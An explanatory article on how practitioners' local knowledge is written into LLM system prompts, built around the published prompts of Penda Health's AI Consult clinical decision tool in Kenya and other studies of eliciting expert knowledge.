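# Domain knowledge in system prompts: how local expert input shapes LLM behaviour and how it can fail

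## System prompts and the people who write them

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an organisation gives a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, before a user's first message. It typically states the assistant's purpose, which tools it may use and how it should format its answers. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors, found that operational instructions like these dominate the text, well ahead of statements of values or rules about refusal. Some system prompts also include knowledge from a particular workplace, such as which drug a clinic prescribes first or which command builds a software project. Clinicians, teachers and engineers supply this knowledge because it was missing from the model's training data, or because the model learned a general rule that does not hold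 where they work.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool reviews the record of a patient's visit and alerts the clinician to possible errors. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. The study lists the equipment and tests available to them. The clinics have no CT scanners on site, so patients who need a scan have to go to a specialised centre.

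Suppose a clinic like Penda's wants its assistant to account for the missing scanner. Without that fact, a model may answer a question about a head injury by advising a CT scan. This is reasonable in a large hospital, but the clinical officer needs help deciding whether to send the patient elsewhere and how soon.

### What the model receives

Training leaves an LLM with a fixed set of weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns input text into output text. The model's built-in knowledge comes from these weights, and any other information has to be in the input. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, defines that input as a conversation, meaning a list of messages. Each message has content and a role that identifies its source, and the application, not the model, sets the role. Before the model processes the messages, software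 converts them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in during one request.

A system message applies to the whole conversation, while a user message carries the current request. *Using the system role*, a page of Amazon Web Services developer documentation, puts the two in separate fields of the API request and explains that the system prompt carries over across all user turns. Software can write the user message instead of a person. In AI Consult, the medical records software assembles it from the patient's age, vital signs and complaint, then adds notes, test results and the diagnosis as the visit goes on. The system prompt for each stage of the visit is the same for every patient.

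OpenAI uses the word "system" only for messages that it adds itself, and calls the customer's standing instructions a developer message. Anthropic and AWS call the customer's text the system prompt, which is the more common usage outside OpenAI and the one that fits a clinic's instructions. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not concern these terms.

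A system prompt does not change the model's weights. The model processes the prompt afresh in each conversation and keeps none of it afterwards. If somebody deletes the line about the CT scanner at noon, conversations that start later have no information about the scanner. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page contains the instructions for its own Claude apps, including a slot for the current date. Software fills in the date at the start of every conversation because the weights cannot contain it. Anthropic adds that updates to this prompt do not reach customers who connect to the model through its programming interface (API), so a clinic that builds its own tool that way has to supply even the date.

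### Local guidance and the alternatives

Local guidance means facts, rules, thresholds and examples that practitioners supply and an organisation places in the system prompt because they hold in one setting. Practitioners are the people who do the work the assistant is meant to support. One example of local guidance is "This clinic has no CT scanner; advise referral if the patient needs a scan." An instruction to answer in a certain file format is not local guidance, because it reflects the needs of the software and no practitioner had to supply it. A textbook definition of anaemia is not local guidance either, because it holds in every setting.

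The clinic could also convey the fact with a few-shot example, a sample input and desired output for the model to imitate. The input would be the record of a patient with a serious head injury, and the output would be a recommendation to refer the patient for a scan. The example can show how urgent the wording should be, which a bare statement of the fact does not. But it is longer, and a reader may find it harder to say exactly what rule it illustrates.

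Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. *From Intent to AI Pipelines* (2026), which describes a system for scientists who are not AI specialists, defines it as adjusting a subset of a model's parameters to suit a specific task and dataset. To teach the model about the scanner, the clinic would need to collect cases in which a scan is indicated and the right answer is a referral, then train the model and check it. The resulting model may refer patients reliably, but it would contain no sentence about the scanner that a person could read, and the clinic would have to start again if it later moved to a different model.

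Retrieval searches a document store for each question and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. The search usually compares meanings. Software converts every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The clinic's equipment list would go into the store, but a question about a child who fell from a wall does not much resemble an equipment list, so the search may return a protocol for head injuries and miss the list. If the line about equipment is in the system prompt instead, the model receives it with every question.

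Many systems use both the prompt and retrieval. *AutoSAM* (2026) describes an assistant that writes input files for an engineering simulation code. Its developers put the foundational knowledge and a few sample files in the system instructions, where the model always has them, and left the full user guide and theory manual to retrieval because the context window could not hold everything. This suggests that, as a rough rule, a clinic can put short facts that bear on many questions in the prompt and keep longer documents, such as a forty-page treatment protocol, in the retrieval store.

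A persona prompt instructs a model to act as an expert but supplies no expert knowledge. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of how such prompts change a model's internal computation, used several, including "You are a medical doctor specializing in cardiology." A sentence like this may change an answer's tone or the subjects it emphasizes, but it cannot supply local facts such as which machines are in a building in Nairobi. Personas and expert knowledge often appear in the same prompt. AWS's sample prompt, for example, opens with a compliance expert persona and then gives a four-step procedure, so it takes some care to determine which part affects the model's answers.

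Finally, a clinical officer could type the fact into the assistant's personal settings, or repeat it in each question. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about system prompts, places such user-defined instructions at the lowest level of control, below developers' and operators' instructions that the user cannot see or change. A user's own instructions also help only the person who wrote them, so a colleague on the night shift would still get the advice to order a scan.

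| Method | Where "no CT scanner on site" sits | What it costs to add | How it is later changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local guidance | In a line or a few-shot example of the system prompt | Minutes of writing, and some extra tokens in every request | Someone edits the line, and the next conversation uses the new text |
| Fine-tuning | Somewhere in the weights, with no readable entry | Training cases, a training run and checks | New cases and another run |
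| Retrieval | In a document in the store | A search system to build and maintain; after that, little for each fact | Someone replaces the document and updates the search index |
| Persona prompt | Nowhere | One sentence, which does not contain the fact | There is nothing to change |
| User's own instructions | In one person's settings or messages | A minute for each clinician | Each clinician edits a separate copy |

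### Why organisations choose the prompt, and what it cannot do

The main reason, as the table shows, is that a prompt is quick to change. It also adds little computation, although the model has to process the whole system prompt with every request. Providers reduce this processing with a prompt cache, which stores the processed form of an opening stretch of text that does not change. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a system designed to use such a cache. Its developers fix the knowledge files before a run and pin them to the top of the system prompt so that many sessions can reuse the processed text. They put whatever changes between sessions in the user message. A clinic's local guidance suits the same arrangement because facts such as the lack of a scanner stay the same from one patient to the next.

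Another advantage of system prompts is that people who do not program can read them. A head nurse can check whether the line about the CT scanner is true, which would be impossible with a set of weights. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a paper on regulating systems that people steer with ordinary language, lists ease of reading and modification among the apparent advantages of such instructions, and ambiguity and inconsistent effectiveness among the drawbacks. It notes that a choice as small as "must" or "should" can affect how a model responds. So even after confirming that the line is true, the nurse cannot tell what the model will do with it.

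A system prompt can also be reused with a different model. Korom and colleagues point out that because AI Consult relies on a prompted general model instead of a fine-tuned one, Penda can switch to a cheaper or more capable model with little effort. Penda chose OpenAI's GPT-4o largely because it answered fast enough for the advice to arrive before the clinician had moved on. However, a different model could apply the same prompt more strictly or more leniently. Penda's staff had adjusted the wording and examples in testing until the tool raised alerts at about the right rate, so a change of model is a reason to test the prompt again.

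A system prompt cannot guarantee that a model will follow it. Developers train their models to put a deploying organisation's instructions ahead of a user's in most conflicts, but this training is imperfect. The context window also limits how much a prompt can hold. Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, argue that retrieval can supply only knowledge that somebody has recorded, and that a prompt can convey only what its writer already knows to include. Much of an experienced clinician's judgement has never been recorded, and a prompt writer would not know to include it. Anyone at the clinic could mention the missing scanner in a sentence. When a clinical officer decides that one child with a fever can go home and another cannot, the reasons may be much harder to put into words, and Kovalerchuk and Fegley propose a structured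 dialogue with the expert to draw them out.

### Who knows, who writes and who answers for the text

The clinical officer who has had to send patients across the city for a scan knows that the clinic has no scanner, but somebody else may write the line about it in the system prompt. Penda developed AI Consult with its records software vendor and its own clinical quality and IT teams, but a smaller organisation might leave the job to a single engineer, who then depends on being able to reach the right people. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues, 2026) reports an industrial case study on visualising simulation data. It starts from the observation that a few experts typically hold the critical knowledge, and their limited time becomes a bottleneck for everyone else.

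The operator, who deploys the model and controls its system prompt, is responsible for the prompt's final text. The term comes from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models. It covers companies and individuals that use the model through Anthropic's API, typically to build a product. By accepting Anthropic's usage policies, operators take on responsibility for appropriate use of the model on their platforms. Anthropic notes that operators often do not follow conversations as they happen. An operator can be a hospital group or a single programmer, because the term refers to a role in the conversation, not a kind of entity. A programmer who builds a tool for personal use is both operator and user.

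In a clinic, the user is usually not the person who wrote the system prompt, and often cannot see it. Anthropic instructs its models to assume this unless the context indicates otherwise. *Prompt Governance?* reports that most providers of general-purpose models keep their own system prompts confidential, although some companies publish them and some jurisdictions have begun to require or encourage disclosure in specific contexts. Penda printed its prompts in full, which is partly why its case is so useful. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias arising from system prompts, finds that the company that develops a model does not know every way it will be used, the organisation that deploys it is not aware of its limitations, and the people who use it often do not know what instructions shape its answers.

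The clinical officer who uses the assistant every day is most likely to recognise a false statement about the clinic in the system prompt, but may not be able to read the prompt. The engineer who can read it may never have worked in the building. An error can then persist until its effects are odd enough that a user complains and someone traces the complaint back to a line of text.

### Mistaken guidance and stale guidance

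Such an error can enter the prompt in two ways. One is mistaken guidance, which was wrong when somebody wrote it. Penda's list of resources, for instance, has a middle category between tests that are quick and cheap and those that require a referral. Liver function tests are in this category because a clinic can order them, but they are expensive or the results arrive after the visit. If a writer shortened the list to "available" and "unavailable" and put liver function tests in the second group with CT scans, the assistant might stop suggesting a test that the clinic could have ordered. The clinical officer would see no sign of the mistake, because the assistant would also leave the test out if the patient did not need it.

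Stale guidance was correct when it was written but has since become wrong. One of Penda's prompts does not require a blood pressure reading for children under 12. According to the instructions for the physicians who graded the visits, these readings were missing from the records because the clinics had no child-sized cuffs. If Penda buys the cuffs but doesn't update the prompt, the tool will keep accepting records without a reading that staff can now take. A careful review before launch could catch the error about liver tests but not this one, because the line was still correct then.

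## What practitioners write: the published prompts of a Kenyan clinic network

AI Consult has five system prompts, one for each stage of a patient's visit: vital signs and the main complaint, clinical notes, investigations (laboratory tests and scans), diagnosis, and treatment. Korom and colleagues print all five in an appendix. The prompts run to a few thousand words, but only a small part is local guidance in the strict sense, meaning lines that hold only at Penda. Those lines are mixed in with definitions of alert levels, formatting instructions and sample patients.

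### From the record to an alert

When a clinician leaves a field of the medical record, such as the diagnosis, after filling it in, the records software sends a request to GPT-4o. Penda used the August 2024 version, according to *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), OpenAI's account of a study it funded. Each request starts a new conversation containing only the fixed prompt for that stage and the patient's data.

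The model therefore has no access to its own earlier alerts. If the clinician changes a prescription in response to one, the software sends the amended record in a new conversation, and the model may flag the change as a problem. This design could partly explain why one clinician complained in Penda's survey that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management".

The model replies in JSON, a text format that software can read. The reply contains one colour, a reason for it and an action for the clinician to consider. Green shows a check mark, yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

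*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool's first version, in which clinicians pressed a button and chose one of four system prompts. The most comprehensive prompt returned several paragraphs of feedback. In the newer version, the colour largely determines whether a busy clinician reads the advice at all, so a line in the prompt that moves a case from yellow to red can matter as much as one that changes the advice.

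### Six kinds of content

Penda's prompts mix different kinds of lines under headings such as "Key Principles". The lines fall into six categories: local facts, treatment rules, resource limits, severity thresholds, cautions about the model's tendencies, and few-shot examples, though some lines fit two categories.

The clearest local fact is in the treatment prompt, which states that Zefcolin is a brand of cough syrup, not a cephalosporin, and that adults and children over two can take it for a cough. Cephalosporins are a family of antibiotics, and many of their names begin with "cef", such as cefuroxime, which appears in several of Penda's sample records. A model with little training data on Zefcolin could mistake it for one. The same prompt puts antibiotics for a confirmed viral illness under red, so a clinician who prescribed the syrup for a cold might then get a pop-up about misuse of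 antibiotics.

Korom and colleagues gave the physicians who graded Penda's visits a list of more than a dozen local drug names and their ingredients. Zefcolin, for instance, contains a cough suppressant, a decongestant and an antihistamine. A second list explained abbreviations such as "dib" (difficulty in breathing). Of these terms, the prompts explain only Zefcolin and MUAC, an upper-arm measurement that shows whether a child is malnourished.

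GPT-4o presumably coped with most of the others, but not all. When physicians reviewed 1,469 records from the first version of the tool for Agweyu and colleagues, they found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 responses. In 14 of these, the model had misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. It expanded "FGC", which Penda's clinicians write for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. In another case it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. None of the five later prompts explains FGC or mentions the altitude, although a line as short as the one about Zefcolin would be enough for either.

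Penda's prompts also include local facts about its software and workflow that a model could not have learned from medical textbooks. The complaint field automatically includes the words "Severity and duration: Not recorded", even when the clinician has described both in the notes, so Penda instructs the model to look there. Without that line, the model might fault the clinician for an omission that the software created. The notes prompt also explains that the laboratory has usually not run any tests at that stage.

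Treatment rules are closer to what a textbook contains. For urinary infections in adults and pregnant women in Kenya, the prompt lists nitrofurantoin and cephalosporins as the drugs to try first. It excludes cotrimoxazole, sold as Septrin, from this list. The stated reason is the drug's role in managing tuberculosis. A model without this rule might rate a prescription for cotrimoxazole green, since doctors in many places have long used it for such infections. With the rule, it would probably rate the prescription yellow, which Penda defines to include acceptable drugs that are not the first choice.

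The longest treatment rule covers dehydration in children under five and comes from World Health Organization (WHO) guidance. A severely dehydrated child needs intravenous fluid, first 30 mL per kilogram of body weight and then 70 mL per kilogram, at a rate that depends on age. A child with some dehydration should drink 75 mL per kilogram of oral rehydration solution (ORS), a mixture of water, salts and sugar, over four hours. A child who is not dehydrated needs 10 mL per kilogram after each loose stool, and every child should receive zinc. These rules apply in many countries, so they are not strictly local guidance, and they were probably in GPT-4o's training data. Including them in the prompt still gives the model the exact figures, so it does not have to recall them or choose between published schedules.

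The prompts handle resource limits with general rules. In the investigations prompt, Penda instructs the model not to count a test as missing if a higher-level facility would normally do it. If such a test is important, the model should return yellow and suggest a referral. Penda gives "advanced imaging" as an example but never states in the prompt that its clinics have no CT scanner, so the model has to infer that the rule covers CT scans.

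The physician graders worked from Penda's full list of resources, which also covers items such as ultrasound and X-rays. The model received a principle instead of this list. A principle is shorter and stays true if Penda buys a new machine, but it leaves borderline items to the model's judgement. For example, GPT-4o might raise a red alert because a clinician had not ordered a chest X-ray for suspected pneumonia. The graders had instructions not to penalise the missing X-ray, because most of the clinics cannot do one.

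The treatment prompt has no comparable principle for drugs and doesn't list what the pharmacy stocks. In the survey, one clinician asked Penda to include "locally available drugs", and another wanted Kenyan guidelines for conditions such as meningitis and heart attack.

### Thresholds, cautions and examples

Every prompt defines what counts as green, yellow and red, and these severity thresholds take up far more space than the local facts. In the diagnosis prompt, Penda instructs the model to return red if the clinician has left out a serious and evident condition. The example is a patient with a cough whose blood count shows anaemia. Even if bronchitis explains the cough, the rating should stay red until the clinician adds anaemia to the diagnosis.

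Korom and colleagues report a real visit that closely resembles this example. A child aged two and a half came in with vomiting, and the clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis. The blood count showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. AI Consult returned red, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. GPT-4o could probably have recognised anaemia from those numbers without the prompt, but it might have mentioned it under yellow, or approved the tonsillitis diagnosis because it fitted the main complaint.

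Other thresholds make the tool interrupt clinicians less often. The notes prompt reserves red for serious gaps, which exclude, for example, a missing sexual history in a patient with a mild sore throat. Penda added this leniency after early tests, in which the model's requests for fuller histories were reasonable but would have changed clinicians' documentation too much. The diagnosis prompt assigns yellow to a severe diagnosis, such as meningitis, that fits the record but still needs confirmation, and tells the model to advise urgent referral or further tests. The clinician already suspects the disease in such a case, so a pop-up may add little. But yellow advice appears only when the clinician opens a bell notification, so the clinician can miss the advice to refer urgently.

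Penda also wrote cautions against habits it expected or had seen in the model. The diagnosis prompt includes an instruction to consider local epidemiology (which diseases are common in the area) "without over-indexing on tropical diseases". All five prompts place the clinic in Nairobi, Kenya, and that detail alone might lead a model to suggest malaria for a child with a fever and an ordinary cold. The caution discourages this but does not specify how much weight to give tropical diseases.

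OpenAI says the prompts include Kenyan epidemiological context, but the printed text contains little of it beyond the location and the caution. The physician graders had a list of diseases more common in Kenya and a rule about malaria tests. If a patient had a fever with no clear source, a missing malaria test was a critical omission. If the symptoms pointed to another cause, the test was optional, though more worthwhile for someone who had been in a malarial area. A clinician can check a rule like that much more easily than a phrase like "over-indexing".

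The prompts also contain 16 few-shot examples, four for vital signs and three for each of the other stages, all based on shortened patient records in Penda's format. In the treatment prompt, the yellow example is a five-year-old with mild pneumonia whose clinician prescribed amoxicillin for three days and did not mention fluids or fever control. The recommended action is to extend the course to five days and add the missing care. Penda's definitions list incorrect dosage under red and minor adjustments to dosage or duration under yellow, which leaves the boundary between them vague. The example clarifies it by placing a course that is two days too short under yellow.

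Examples can also repeat a rule. Nitrofurantoin appears in the rule on urinary infections and in the green examples of both the treatment and diagnosis prompts. If Kenya's recommendation changed, Penda would have to find and edit all three mentions.

### One visit through the treatment prompt

Korom and colleagues print another visit that shows how these kinds of content work together. A mother brought in a 17-month-old child weighing 11.5 kg who had vomited the day before and now had watery diarrhoea. The child had no fever and was not dehydrated. The stool showed mucus under the microscope, but no blood or parasites. The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis and planned ORS, zinc and metronidazole, a drug that kills certain bacteria and single-celled parasites.

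AI Consult returned red. The model's reason was that metronidazole should not be used for uncomplicated gastroenteritis unless a test has found such a parasite, and the recommended action was to stop the drug and continue with ORS and zinc. The clinician removed the metronidazole.

The treatment prompt does not mention metronidazole. Under red, it lists unsafe or unnecessary medications with a few examples, including antibiotics for a confirmed viral illness, but nobody had confirmed a virus in this child. The model seems to have compared the stool result with its built-in knowledge of what metronidazole treats, then used the prompt to set the severity. The model also went beyond the listed examples in another visit. Penda names sedating antihistamines as a problem in young children, but the model returned red when a clinician prescribed one, combined with a steroid, to a 26-year-old with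 a cold.

The final record for the child with diarrhoea also contains a new instruction to give 115 mL of ORS after every loose stool. This matches the dose in the prompt, 10 mL per kilogram, for a child of 11.5 kg. However, the printed alert does not mention a volume, and the clinician may have already known the dose or seen it in another alert, so the match does not prove that the line in the prompt had an effect.

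The table below shows what might have happened without particular parts of the prompt. The answers in the last column are illustrations, not test outputs. The Zefcolin row also assumes that the clinician prescribed the syrup, which did not happen in this visit.

| Part of the treatment prompt | What it contributes for this child | What a model without it might answer (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
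| Threshold: unnecessary medication is red | The objection to metronidazole appears in a pop-up | The same objection under yellow, where the clinician may never open it |
| Rule: 10 mL of ORS per kilogram after each loose stool if the child is not dehydrated | A dose of 115 mL | "Continue ORS", with no volume |
| Rule: zinc for every child with diarrhoea | Support for the clinician's choice of zinc | Zinc is optional |
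| Fact: Zefcolin is a cough syrup for adults and children over two | An objection because the child is too young | An objection to a second antibiotic |
| Output format and examples | One colour, a short reason and a short action | Several paragraphs about gastroenteritis |

In the Zefcolin row, the model objects to the prescription in both cases, so a count of alerts would show no difference. But a clinician who read that Zefcolin was an unnecessary antibiotic would know this was false and might dismiss the alert, even though the child was too young for the syrup.

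The rule about urinary infections is irrelevant to this visit, as most rules are to most visits, but the model processes it anyway.

### The decision trees that came before

Penda had built clinical guidance into its software before it used an LLM. In 2019 and 2020 it added decision trees to the medical record to remind clinicians what to do for some common conditions. A decision tree is a fixed series of questions with an instruction at the end of each branch. For a child with diarrhoea, the clinician might answer whether the child is dehydrated and how badly, and then see the matching treatment.

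Within 12 months, adherence to guidelines at Penda had risen above 90%, compared with a national baseline of 40%. Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, so the rise cannot all be attributed to the decision trees. The result still shows that simple software can help a lot when clinicians skip steps that the guidelines already spell out. Korom and colleagues found the trees too narrow for the rest of the work, and clinicians still struggled to take histories, reach the right diagnosis and manage patients whose cases did not fit a tree.

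AI Consult covers a wider range of cases, though Penda did not write a rule for each of them. The treatment prompt has a section of specific guidelines for only two conditions, dehydration and urinary infection, plus the note on Zefcolin. For nearly everything else, the tool depends on what GPT-4o learned in training.

The difference is clearest in a case the designers did not foresee. A tree for diarrhoea could have reminded the clinician to give the 17-month-old ORS and zinc, but to catch the metronidazole it would have needed a branch for that drug and a way to read the stool result. GPT-4o needed neither, and it could also read the clinician's free-text notes despite their abbreviations and spelling mistakes. A tree, however, always gives the same reminder for the same data, and a reviewer can trace that reminder to one branch. The prompt's sentence about zinc only makes a reminder more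 likely.

### Missing knowledge and local preference

Some lines in the prompts supply knowledge that the model lacks, while others state Penda's preferences. The line about Zefcolin supplies knowledge, which anyone can check against the label on the bottle. The threshold for unlisted anaemia is a preference. GPT-4o can recognise anaemia without help, and a clinic with different patients could reasonably decide that yellow was enough.

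Many lines are harder to classify. The rule on urinary infections states a fact about what Kenyan practice recommends, but the recommendation reflects a choice about how to use cotrimoxazole. GPT-4o may also have learned this recommendation in training. In the review by Agweyu and colleagues, physicians judged that 99% of the first version's responses agreed fully or mostly with local guidelines. But that version also had system prompts, so the figure does not separate what the model had learned from what the prompts supplied. An ablation, which removes one part of a prompt and measures what changes, could settle the question for each line. Korom and colleagues tested the tool as a whole and report no ablation.

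The two kinds of line fail differently. If the statement about Zefcolin were false, the model would probably repeat the error, because it has little built-in knowledge to contradict it, but a pharmacist who read the prompt could spot the mistake at once. A badly chosen threshold produces too many pop-ups or too few, and the pharmacist couldn't spot it the same way because it isn't a false statement. Each pop-up may look sensible on its own, so Penda can discover the problem only by counting alerts and listening to clinicians. It then has to decide how much interruption a given risk is worth.

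A change of model would also affect the two kinds differently. A newer model might recognise Zefcolin, which would make the line redundant but harmless. But if the new model had no tendency to overdiagnose tropical diseases, the caution against doing so could lead it to underrate malaria in a patient who had just returned from a region where the disease is common.

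## How practitioners' knowledge is collected, and what gets lost

A pharmacist can tell an engineer that Zefcolin is a cough syrup, and the engineer can put that straight into the prompt. Most of what practitioners know takes longer to collect. Someone first has to draw it out of them, which researchers call elicitation, and then specify exactly what the assistant should do with it. A writer then puts this into words, and the team tries the new line on cases and revises it when the answers are wrong.

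Suppose a clinical officer says that a child with a fever can go home "if the child looks well". The model cannot see the child, so the team has to ask what looking well means. The officer might answer that the child is alert, drinking and breathing normally. The team must then decide what the model should do when the record covers only two of these signs. In a trial run, the model may raise an alert for half the children because nobody at the clinic records whether a child is drinking. After a few revisions, the prompt may contain a usable rule, but one narrower than the officer's judgement, which may also draw on how the child reacts to a stranger.

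### The bottleneck in expert systems

AI researchers ran into this difficulty in the 1970s with expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from if-then rules, which engineers wrote with an expert's help. In *Knowledge Engineering* (1984), the developers of MYCIN, an expert system for infectious diseases, recall that putting expert knowledge into a program had already been a bottleneck in an earlier project. They worked in a loop. The expert told the engineer which rule to add or change, the engineer made the change and reran old cases, and the two discussed any problems. The expert then tried new cases until another problem appeared.

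Some experts adding a rule to MYCIN needed to see similar rules before they could decide how strongly the new one should count. MYCIN's developers had assumed that an expert could add a rule without looking at the others or learning how the program would use it, but neither assumption held up well. Penda's clinicians would have similar difficulty setting severity thresholds, since it is hard to say whether a missing detail deserves a red alert without knowing what else does.

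*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes a faster project, PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests. Engineers extracted 55 rules from 100 selected cases in less than 50 hours with a lung specialist. Gaps and inconsistencies in the rules sometimes surprised the specialist, as did wrong diagnoses that followed logically from them. Feigenbaum's explanation is that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and that working through many specific cases can bring out this hidden knowledge.

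An LLM's built-in knowledge reduces how much a team needs to collect from experts, but it can also hide gaps in what the team collected. An expert system with a missing rule might reach no conclusion, whereas an LLM will usually produce a plausible answer anyway, so the team is less likely to notice that it forgot to ask the expert something.

Kovalerchuk and Fegley try to reduce how many questions an expert has to answer. Three yes-or-no factors, such as whether a child is alert, drinking normally and breathing normally, give eight combinations to ask about, and twenty factors give more than a million. They assume that an improvement in one factor never makes the overall decision worse. If the clinical officer would refer a child who is drinking and breathing normally but is not alert, the officer would also refer one who is not alert and has trouble drinking, breathing or both, so one answer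 covers four of the eight combinations.

The assumption fails for a factor like body temperature, where both high and low values are bad signs, unless the team rewords it as "the temperature is normal". The method also depends on having the right factors. Kovalerchuk and Fegley use an LLM to suggest factors the expert might not mention, but any factor that neither the expert nor the LLM suggests is left out of the model.

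### Deciding what the assistant should look for

*When the Domain Expert Has No Time* (Kothari, Vossler et al., 2026) describes a project at a safety-net hospital in San Francisco, which serves patients with few other sources of care. Its 23 inpatient social workers together spend more than 300 hours a week reading patients' charts before meeting them, looking for problems with housing, food, transport and the like. Data scientists wanted an LLM to summarise this information, but the social workers could spare only an hour every few weeks, plus occasional emails.

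The data scientists first shadowed the social workers and wrote a prompt themselves, but they still did not understand the job well enough. They considered using old consultation notes as example summaries, but the notes recorded conversations with patients, not the contents of the charts. Textbooks were too far from hospital practice. When the social workers described their requirements in general terms, the data scientists could not turn them into clear prompts, and the social workers had no time to refine the prompts themselves.

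The hardest part was specifying what information the summary should include. Nobody had written down how to read a chart before meeting a patient, and no examples of a good summary existed. The team therefore split the summary into 15 items, such as housing and alcohol use, and defined each one separately. It also recruited clinicians and clinical researchers with some experience of data science, who had more time than the social workers and knew more about patients than the data scientists. These recruits tried to follow the same instructions as the model on a small set of notes, and referred only the questions they could not settle to the social workers.

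The mental health prompt went through four versions. A second LLM checked the extracted information against the patient notes. The table shows the share it accepted as correct.

| Version | What the team added for mental health | Main source of the addition | Accepted: mental health | Accepted: all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to find any mention of mental health and related actions | Data scientists | 80% | 77% |
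| 2 | Interventions to look for, such as psychiatric holds | Onboarding documents for new social workers | 88% | 88% |
| 3 | A definition that includes depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts | Clinicians and clinical researchers | 93% | 91% |
| 4 | Examples of what to include and exclude | Past social work notes | 95% | 95% |

The gains were largest where the model needed specialised terms. The accepted share for outpatient therapy rose from 51% to 90%, while the share for food insecurity went from 100% to 99%. This suggests that defining food insecurity would have wasted the social workers' limited time. It also shows how much a team can collect from existing documents before consulting an expert.

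However, the judge was not a social worker. It accepted 92% of the extracted reasons for consulting a social worker, but human annotators who checked the final prompt agreed with the model on only 65%. Across all items, they agreed with it 89% of the time. The annotators were data scientists and the clinically trained recruits, because the social workers had no time for this check either. Their agreement with the model therefore measures how well it followed the team's definitions, and could be high even if a definition missed something important to social workers.

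Some knowledge was lost in the process. The team had planned an item on interpersonal violence, but only the social workers had the professional judgement to identify it. Nobody else could check the results, so the team broadened the item to "safety concerns". The broader item was easier to validate, but it no longer separates violence from milder concerns. The social workers also found that some definitions were wrong because the onboarding documents were out of date, which the data scientists could not have known from reading them.

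### Asking for cases instead of rules

If experts find it hard to state rules, a team can ask them to work through examples. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks that a researcher spent with a team building a chatbot for university instructors. The experts were consultants who advise instructors on teaching. Their contributions went into training data and evaluation criteria, not a system prompt, but this team also had to get experts to share how they work.

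The developers first hoped to record real consultations, but dropped the idea because recording could discourage instructors from speaking openly and damage their trust in the service. They then staged conversations with four participants, which produced too little material and a lot of filler to clean up. Finally, they built a simulator in which an LLM played an instructor with a problem and an expert typed a reply. Eighteen paid experts produced more than 130 dialogues this way.

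The simulator let experts work at their own pace, but it also reduced what they contributed. Its questions became repetitive, and one expert could manage only two or three conversations at a sitting. Several experts felt that short typed answers left out the reasoning behind their advice. The team still needed more data, so it generated dialogues modelled on the experts' until it had 1,000. These generated dialogues made up much of the data, and the team did not check them directly before using them to train the model.

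The experts also helped write criteria for an LLM judge in three 90-minute workshops. Some found it hard to remember that they were reviewing the criteria and not the chatbot. They could not immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores, so most of their edits were small. The experts found rating whole conversations too tedious, so the developers took over, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would judge. This saved time, but no expert was there to object if a developer misunderstood a criterion and misapplied it.

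Trust affected what the consultants were willing to share. They were comfortable contributing because colleagues at their own university ran the project, and some would have been less willing to help a company. Even so, one said of the simulator, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks". The university paid them by the hour, but they had little control over later uses of what they typed. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms specify those uses and that teams consider agreements limiting them. These steps would also help the team, because experts who worry about being replaced have a reason to leave out their most valuable advice.

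PATH, a global health organisation, instead asked Kenyan nurses for situations in which they needed help, and left the answers to others. Wanjiru and Newton (2025), in *Using human-centered design to shape locally relevant AI in health care*, report that nearly all the nurses were new to AI, so the team began by explaining what an LLM is. The nurses could record their cases as audio, in their own words. According to *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, 145 nurses in three counties produced 7,606 scenarios, in workshops and later online.

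In a pilot with eight nurses, the team wanted questions the nurses needed answered, but many listed questions they would ask a patient. The team reworded the task to ask what the nurses would want to know before making a decision. It also lowered its target from 100 questions in a day to between 30 and 40 scenarios, because quality fell as the nurses tired.

PATH's *Designing Trust* (2025), a guide based on this work and similar projects in Nigeria and Rwanda, reports that 51 clinicians answered 5,107 of the Kenyan scenarios. The result was a dataset for testing models rather than a set of instructions, but an operator could still use such cases to find out what its prompt needs to cover. For example, if many nurses ask what to do when a test is unavailable, the prompt probably needs a line about it.

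### How Penda revised its prompts

Penda had an advantage over the teams in San Francisco and at the university, because its own clinical quality staff helped develop the tool and its clinicians used it every day. The quality staff drew up the requirements and tested the tool with the IT team before launch. They kept revising it during the first month of use, from 30 January to 28 February 2025. Korom and colleagues report that Penda gathered clinicians' views through online surveys and virtual roundtables, and observed clinicians at work in every clinic.

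Before launch, Penda loosened the threshold for missing history, which had been triggering too many red alerts. It kept the threshold strict for vital signs, because the choice of tests and the diagnosis both depend on them, and added few-shot examples to make sure that missing vital signs triggered red alerts. After launch, Penda responded to clinicians' feedback by stopping the tool from asking for tests that its clinics could not do and history that they did not routinely collect.

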